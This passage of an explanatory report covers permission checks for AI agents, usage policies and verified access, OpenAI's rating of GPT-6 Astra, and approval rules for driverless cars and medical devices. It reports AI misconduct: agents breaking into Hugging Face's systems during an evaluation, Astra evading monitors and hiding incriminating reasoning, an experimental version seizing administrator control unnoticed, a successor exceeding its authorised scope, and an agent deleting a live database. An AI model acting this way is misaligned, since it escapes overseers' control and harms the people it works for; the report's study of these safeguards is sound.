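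Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had stood out enough for someone to refuse or flag them. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a command could look ordinary and still affect the wrong person's job. The classifier has trouble with such cases because it doesn't receive the tool results that would show who owns each job. Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests measure different kinds of work.

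Neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode. The 81% applies to four kinds of artificial task on one version of the product, and 78 of the 115 misses came from one of them, clearing out stored files. Without those tasks, the miss rate would be 64%, which is still high. An operator whose instructions often leave the target unclear should expect a miss rate closer to this test's than to Anthropic's.

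The check also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it received (31.9%). *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out that holding back may be right when authorisation is genuinely unclear, so some of these blocks may have been defensible. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without a permission check. The check therefore made only a small difference on ambiguous requests, and a clearer instruction would probably help more.

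### Judging a command by its effects

A command's text may not show what the command will do. The same cleanup command may delete only old build files in one project but source code in another, depending on how each project defines it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check called Caper, which runs each command once in an isolated copy of the project and records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A model then compares these effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

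Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, well below the rate for any of the six existing systems they compared, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. They designed the benchmark themselves, and each system attempted each task only once. Caper also works only for effects that stay inside the isolated copy. It can't test a bank transfer or an email by sending it, because restoring the copy's earlier state wouldn't undo either one.

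### How much of the protection comes from the check?

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test how well coding agents resist planted instructions. It prepared 72 scenarios and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with Codex's Auto-review, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

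This comparison is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Without any permission check, attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. The OpenAI figures show the effect of a checking model more clearly. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time without Auto-review and 5.83% with it, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

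### User-written rules

A standing rule lets a person decide once, before the agent starts work and before fatigue sets in. Rules that mark actions "allow", "ask" or "deny" therefore seem a good answer to constant approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people who write such rules are better protected.

In August 2026, 113 participants each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and personal errands. All were US residents who did not work in the software industry. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

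One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote four standing rules in advance, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules first |
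|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the assistant completed most of the necessary actions and participants felt about equally in control.

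The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 out-of-task actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the participants for approval, and they approved 133.

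Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision, even if it seems a cautious compromise. Every attempt to read private information in the simulation went beyond the assigned tasks, so "never" would have blocked all of them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", though they could not have known what the assistant would attempt.

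This account does not explain why participants with rules approved more of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, at 66.8% compared with 40.3% for participants who reviewed every action individually. Those with rules may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the main risks, but Yan did not test this, and the study cannot establish the cause.

The study was short and involved no real money or data. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after the random assignment ended, although the result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned. The four categories were broad, and more specific rules, such as a spending limit for each shop, might have led to fewer "ask" answers.

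The second group's results also show that it matters who makes the final decision. The model referred all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. The overreach went through in this simulation because participants approved it. If the software had instead blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also the three necessary actions.

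A firm rule also depends on software recognising the actions it covers. Yan separately tested a model that sorted 120 software tools into categories, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. An operator can avoid most of these errors by having a person check the categories in advance.

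### Which actions a person should still decide

How well people review an agent's actions depends heavily on what they are shown. Participants who reviewed every action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks and people differed too much to compare these results directly, but Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, read a plain-language description of each action and had no other work to do. An operator can create similar conditions for a small number of important decisions.

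A rough calculation can identify those decisions. Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous, m the share of dangerous actions that the automated check misses, h the share of those misses that a person would catch, and L the loss if the action goes ahead. The expected benefit of human review is then:

p × m × h × L

Suppose m is 17% and a careful reviewer would catch half of the misses. Reviewing a routine command with a 0.1% chance of causing £100 of damage is then worth less than a penny. Reviewing a change to a live database with a 1% chance of causing £100,000 of damage is worth £85, which easily justifies a few minutes' work. If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and catches only 5% of the misses, the £85 falls to £8.50.

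*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions in a similar way, by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows low-risk actions, and sends the remainder to a person. With a model to check the ordinary actions in that remainder, a person would still need to decide whether an agent may:

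- delete or overwrite data that has no separate backup, or change a live system that many people depend on;
- give itself or anyone else more access, or weaken a security control;
- make a large payment, publish something or send confidential information outside the organisation;
- act on something that may belong to another person, when the instruction does not identify it clearly.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software professionals and surveyed another 115. Participants were generally comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access but set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

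An approval request has to give the reviewer enough information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the request restate what the user wanted, identify the exact action, explain the combined consequence of the steps so far and make claims the reviewer can check. The combined consequence matters because several harmless steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer list and to email a supplier, but not to send the supplier that list.

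For PocketOS, a useful request would have included the task (fixing the staging copy), the proposed action (deleting a volume that held the live database and its backups), a warning that nobody could restore them from within the system, and a link to the volume's record. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach, so that the agent does not propose a slight variation of the same idea.

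If such requests arrive dozens of times a day, reviewers will soon start approving these without reading them too. The operator would then do better to reduce the agent's access, or to add backups and delays so that fewer of its actions are irreversible.

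## What uses do AI companies permit, and how do they limit access?

AI companies permit most lawful uses of their models, ban a list of harmful ones, and require safeguards such as human review where a mistake could cost someone their health, home or job. They reserve a few dangerous abilities, especially finding and exploiting security flaws, for customers they have vetted. A developer can limit use at five layers:

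1. A published usage policy sets out what no customer may do.
2. Extra conditions apply to high-risk uses, such as medical advice.
3. A contract makes the policy binding. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, incorporate the company's usage policies. A developer can also agree different limits with a particular customer.
4. Verified access gives selected customers abilities that the developer withholds from everyone else.
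5. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can block a request or stop a task.

The policy, the conditions and the contract set out what customers may do. Only refusals and classifiers limit the model's output, and developers use verified access to relax them for customers they trust.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ban

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024. All three companies ban child sexual abuse material, support for terrorism, intimate images made without consent, fraud, malicious hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. The policies are mainly lists of banned uses and differ most in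 the areas below.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing them, including software for targeting or fire control | Bans developing, buying or using them | Does not name them, but bans facilitating violence, terrorism and illegal activity |
| Police work | Bans making or suggesting decisions such as whom to investigate or arrest | Requires OpenAI's review and approval | Does not name it, but bans tracking people without their consent |
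| Politics | Bans deception, such as invented statements by a candidate | Bans political campaigning and lobbying | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |
| High-stakes decisions | Requires review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved | Requires human review | Requires human supervision if the decision could materially harm someone's rights |
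| Exceptions | Tailored contracts with some government customers, and verification programmes | Case by case, for a named partner, use and set of conditions | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or a public benefit that outweighs the harm |

If a police force wanted help choosing whom to investigate, Anthropic would therefore forbid it. OpenAI might approve it after a review, although it bans using a profile of someone as the sole basis for predicting that they will commit a crime. Under Google's policy, the force would have to work out whether any of the general bans applied.

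Exceptions can make a ban harder to follow. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Usage Policy Update* that its earlier exceptions for police back-office tools had sometimes made it difficult to tell which uses it permitted. The current policy still lets police and courts use Claude for legal research.

Some bans protect the developer's business as well as the public. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models. It argues that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real risk, but the ban also protects OpenAI from competitors. OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. Both rules give the companies grounds to stop attackers, but independent researchers who look for faults without permission could also lose access.

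### Conditions on high-risk uses

A landlord might use a model to rank applicants for a flat and reject those at the bottom. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person with authority to change the ranking has to review it first, and the landlord has to tell the applicants that AI was used. OpenAI also requires human review of high-stakes actions in housing, but its policy does not require the landlord to tell the applicants. Google requires human supervision because a rejection could materially harm the applicants.

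Anthropic sets conditions on using Claude to make recommendations in eleven areas, including legal advice, credit and immigration status. An earlier update described these conditions as requirements for "high-risk consumer-facing use cases", but the current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives its human review requirement for a few decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for paying only part of a claim.

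The conditions are stricter when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. It must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model, so that a warehouse robot, for example, cannot exceed its maximum speed even if Claude sends a command to go faster.

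Human review of advice and decisions is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic requires the reviewer to examine each recommendation "meaningfully", but the landlord's reviewer could still tire of repeated approvals and start approving every ranking after a few seconds.

### How the companies enforce their policies

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or limit or end their access. OpenAI also monitors use, and lets customers appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Neither company states in its policy what share of violations it detects.

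Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company monitors use of the Gemini API, the service through which software developers use its models. Automated systems scan requests for violations, and staff may review projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Google keeps prompts, any added context and the model's responses for 55 days for this purpose. It may first email the customer to ask about the use, then limit or suspend access. It closes accounts only for serious violations. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can also lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account.

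Monitoring has a weakness in computer security, where the same request may be lawful from one person and criminal from another. A customer who asks a model to find flaws in a server may own the server or be planning to steal from its owner. The request may not show which, so developers have started to check the customer as well.

### Verified access

OpenAI used to require developers to submit their applications for review and, until October 2022, to wait for approval, according to the changelog in its usage policies. In November 2022, it stopped requiring registration and said it would monitor for violations instead. Its 2026 policy again requires prior approval for selected cases, including national security work, law enforcement and services that give third parties direct access to its models.

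OpenAI has a separate approval system for computer security, called Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers, Blue and Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Red also covers authorised attacks to test a system's defences, and the development of exploits, which are working methods of attacking a flaw. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many people who defend computer systems had been running into high refusal rates across advanced models.

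An individual who wants Blue access goes through several checks, which OpenAI describes on its help page:

1. The applicant needs an eligible paid plan and must be at least 18.
2. They set up at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key.
3. They verify their identity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to approve them. Completing the earlier steps does not guarantee access.

Only organisations can apply for Red. Approval in either tier covers a particular organisation or account but does not activate access by itself. An administrator chooses which employees or projects may use the access, and in OpenAI's coding app the setting stays off until the user turns it on for a request. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, and they cannot transfer their access to anyone else. OpenAI warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

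Security firms that want to use the models for their clients have to join a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists safeguards for these engagements that can include identity checks, a defined scope for each test, logging and human oversight. The partner keeps the access, and the client receives only the results. Anthropic runs its own verification programmes for computer security and the life sciences.

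These checks make it harder for a stranger to get access to a less restricted model. They cannot confirm that every later request is legitimate, because a security key identifies the person signing in but not the owner of the server they want to test.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

A release gate is a test a model must pass or a condition it must meet before its developer releases it. OpenAI sets its gates in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for classifying dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they require. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under the framework.

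According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can, without human guidance, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can, again without human guidance, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra. It then gathered more evidence:

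- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws.
- The model might have met those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
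- Experts set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it found a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. The release began two days later.

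### Which safeguards let OpenAI release it

The gate covered both deliberate misuse and the possibility of Astra exceeding its authorisation unprompted. OpenAI tested for misuse with a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A user who keeps trying could still get past refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and separate classifiers also check requests. But it shows why OpenAI looks for patterns across conversations and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts the company considers risky.

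OpenAI built a test for unauthorised action around an incident in July 2026, when agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Fast Company Middle East reports OpenAI's figures as 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra on an evaluation informed by the same incident.

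A model that has no failures in n independent tests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests, and everyday work may prompt misbehaviour in situations the tests did not cover.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. If the monitor intervenes when software is calling the model directly, the task stops.

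However, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These failures weaken the case for relying on the monitor as a second line of defence, but OpenAI found them mainly in tests that asked for evasion, so they don't show that Astra tries to escape monitoring in ordinary use.

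OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it describes and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Astra had also gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials requested no changes. An independent critique, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, argues that the evidence does not justify several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment.

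Restricting access at release also cannot prevent harm during development. Yeni Şafak reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. OpenAI's measures for Astra and similar models include stricter isolation and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it.

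### Who can use Astra's full abilities

The public version of Astra refuses advanced security tasks such as exploit discovery, according to Fast Company Middle East. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported at launch that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would get no access to the model. The first testers with full access to Astra's security abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

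OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue customers. By late November it had done so only for Blue users in organisations that also held Red approval. The table shows the rules for Astra, for its successor GPT-6.2 Astra and for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model.

| Access | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
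| Daybreak Blue | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, long-running tasks and even work with no obvious connection to security. Defenders without Red approval may therefore be unable to use the model to protect themselves from attackers with similar tools.

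### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope in tests. The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not do so reliably, and OpenAI shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported the decision on 29 September, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out.

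Stricter vetting of customers would not have solved this problem, because the model could exceed its scope while working for an honest user. The decision also shows that a good result for one version does not guarantee a good result for the next, so a developer has to repeat its scope tests for each version.

OpenAI appears to have skipped GPT-6.1 Astra, as its Daybreak help page lists GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not Astra. On 17 November the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new Astra as better at professional work and cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Neither quality is related to why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the relevant evidence would be the new model's results on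 the same scope tests.

### Pledges to pause

A developer can change the limits it sets for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

A reasonable argument against such a pledge is that a company that stops while less careful competitors continue may lose its influence over how the technology develops without making anyone safer. But a pledge is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and competition makes it harder. Without a stated condition for stopping, outsiders also find it harder to tell whether the company has lowered its standards.

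After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once it had met new safety requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) links the need for stronger safeguards to both the incident and Astra's growing abilities. The pause's usefulness depended on what OpenAI did during it, since time alone does not make a model safer. According to the critique of Astra's system card, pauses in training will also mean little if a company can produce the next generation largely within a week.

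### Who decides on military use?

Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed in 2026 over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. The department's 2020 principles call for AI with well-defined uses, but they do not specify whether the supplier or the military should define those uses.

Anthropic's public policy bans weapons development, targeting software and the tracking of people for battlefield management. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers, to suit their public mission and legal authorities, but only if the restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

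OpenAI likewise requires its own review and approval for national security uses. Approved customers must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and follow OpenAI's bans on mass domestic surveillance. Both companies thus claim a right to refuse uses that a government might consider lawful.

The main argument for leaving the decision to the government is that it is more accountable than a private company. Voters can remove a government, and courts can review its actions, but neither can easily hold a company responsible for national defence. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation could also withdraw a tool that soldiers depend on.

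A developer can argue that the law does not require it to sell its product for every lawful purpose, and that it may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable for a task such as selecting targets. The second argument supports technical limits better than moral ones, because engineers can show that a model misidentifies vehicles in fog, but their expertise does not determine how much surveillance a society should accept.

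A contract can set limits on use before anyone depends on the model. It would need to state which uses are permitted, who resolves disagreements and how much notice the supplier must give before ending access. The supplier may still struggle to check that the customer is complying if the work is classified.

### What a usage policy can do

A usage policy binds the customer but does not by itself constrain the model. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its website, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get a missing file. Anthropic's policy forbids unauthorised access and makes customers responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic would therefore have grounds to suspend the company, but the policy alone would not have stopped the agent from entering the server.

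Punishment also works better against misuse than against unintended behaviour. A fraudster may give up if the risk of losing access outweighs the gain. The company with the broken website never chose to attack its supplier, so a threat of suspension could prevent the attack only by making the company more careful beforehand, for instance by giving the agent fewer passwords or blocking its access to other networks.

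A model's refusals do not always match the company's policy. Anthropic states that a customer whose request is blocked has not necessarily violated its policy, because the safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. A model may also carry out a request that the policy forbids if it fails to detect what the customer is doing.

A policy protects best against unintended behaviour when it requires customers to install a control outside the model, as Anthropic does by requiring machines to have independent safety limits. An inspector can check whether a robot has a working speed limiter without predicting what the model will do, but a general ban on harmful use gives the inspector nothing comparable to check.

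## Which AI systems already need official permission before use?

Driverless cars in California and many AI medical devices in the United States need a government agency's approval before they go into ordinary use. From 2 December 2027, the European Union will require a check before sale for AI used in fields such as recruitment and credit, but developers will usually do this check themselves. All three sets of rules tie approval to a stated use and its conditions, so a company cannot get general approval for its technology.

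### California's three vehicle permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits to the manufacturer of the driving system. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These allow driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which the earlier rules excluded (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

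A company that wants to run driverless cars now goes through these stages:

1. It tests the cars off public roads, in conditions as close as practicable to those it plans to drive in, and shows that it can pay up to $5 million in damages.
2. It obtains a permit to test on public roads with a trained driver in the driver's seat.
3. It obtains a second permit to test without a driver. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, both testing permits last two years, and the company may carry members of the public but cannot charge them.
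4. It applies for a deployment permit, which covers driving outside a test programme. It must have driven at least 50,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It also submits records of collisions, hard braking and cars that stopped in traffic and could not continue.
5. It describes its safety case, which must cover malfunctions, hazards that arise without a malfunction, the AI itself, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The DMV may consult outside experts about it.
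6. The DMV approves a complete application if the company's testing satisfies it that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

A car that still needs a person in the driver's seat can skip the driverless stage. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

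The mileage requirement can reveal common faults, but it is a weak test for rare ones. By the 3/n rule, which also applies to Astra's tests, a fleet that drives 50,000 miles without a fatal crash could still have a true rate of about one every 17,000 miles. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do at least as well. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case to judge the risk of the most serious crashes.

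### Roads, speeds and weather

Each application specifies an operational design domain, the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work. These can include road types, areas, times of day and weather. The company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside this domain. It must also list conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably, such as heavy fog, and explain how a car detects them and what it does next. The car might pull over, for example, or hand control to a remote driver.

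The domain therefore limits what the car can do, much as a gateway limits a software agent. Local officials can also shrink the domain temporarily. If the fire service closes a street, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

The company needs fresh approval before it:

- adds a vehicle model, a type of road or a geographic area;
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
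- changes the approved days or hours;
- removes one of the listed conditions, such as a ban on driving in heavy fog;
- changes the level of automation, for example by no longer requiring a person in the driver's seat.

A company that wants to change the conditions in which the DMV allows its self-driving cars to operate must update its safety case, and most companies must also drive at least another 25,000 test miles. New driving software does not need new approval if those conditions stay the same. This lets a company correct a dangerous fault quickly, but an update could also make every car in the fleet drive worse on roads that the DMV has already approved.

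### Why a robotaxi company needs a second regulator

A company with a DMV permit also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport companies, to carry paying passengers. Covington notes that the 2026 rules left the Commission's requirements unchanged.

The two agencies can reach different conclusions about the same cars. They have overlapping jurisdiction, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city had asked the Commission to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before letting them expand. The Commission approved the expansion anyway, and about ten weeks later the DMV suspended one of the two companies involved.

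### How Cruise lost its permits

That company was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In September 2021 the DMV had allowed it to deploy driverless cars on surface streets in parts of San Francisco, at up to 30 miles per hour and only between 10 pm and 6 am. The Commission let it charge for driverless rides in June 2022, under similar limits, and not in heavy rain or fog.

On 10 August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV then had Cruise halve its driverless fleet of 300 cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

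On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began moving the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet before the car stopped again. She was seriously injured.

Pulling over after a crash was an intended function and is often the safest response. Under its rules, California still asks companies to explain how a car will move out of active traffic lanes, where practicable, after a system failure. Cruise's software carried out the manoeuvre as designed, but it had located the pedestrian incorrectly.

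Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting. Lawyers it hired to investigate later reported that staff had tried to play the full video, probably with connection problems, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. They found no proof of deliberate deception but blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

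On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites four legal grounds, which amount to two complaints, that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also reported that the DMV acted partly because Cruise had not fully disclosed what happened. *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) also describes a series of earlier accidents. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement.

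Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023. A year later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits.

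The DMV could withdraw the permits quickly, but it relied on Cruise for the facts it needed to decide whether to do so. Misrepresenting safety information remains a ground for immediate suspension under the 2026 rules. The rules also explicitly let the DMV impose smaller restrictions, such as a reduced fleet, shorter hours or a person in each car.

If the DMV suspends a company's permit with immediate effect, the company can request a hearing, which the DMV must arrange within 21 days. The suspension continues in the meantime, which protects the public while the facts are in dispute. However, the hearing officer comes from the DMV itself, so the company first has to persuade the agency that suspended its permit.

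### How intended use determines the review of a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA judges that intention from the product's design and from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements. Two companies could therefore face different reviews for similar software if they make different claims about it.

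Suppose a company sells a program that examines head scans. If the company claims only that the program moves scans with suspected bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list, the radiologist still reads every scan, so an error mainly affects how long a patient waits. If the company claims that the program can rule out bleeding without a radiologist, an error could send a patient home untreated, so the FDA would want much stronger evidence.

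The intended use and its risk lead to one of three main routes:

- In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.
- A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable device to compare it with.
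- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

Many low-risk devices need no review before sale, and some health software falls outside the definition of a device altogether.

The approval restricts the company more than the doctor. A doctor may generally use a lawfully sold device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed (off-label use), but the company may not promote it for that purpose. The company's knowledge of off-label use does not by itself prove that it intends that use. These rules leave room for medical judgement, but patients may depend on software for a task that nobody has tested it on.

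### Approving changes to a model in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA submission for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This makes AI devices harder to update, because retraining a model can improve it but may also change its errors. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

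The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A company can include such a plan in any of the three kinds of submission. The company can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The first lists the planned modifications. The second describes how the company will develop, test and introduce them. The third assesses their benefits and risks and explains how the company will control those risks.

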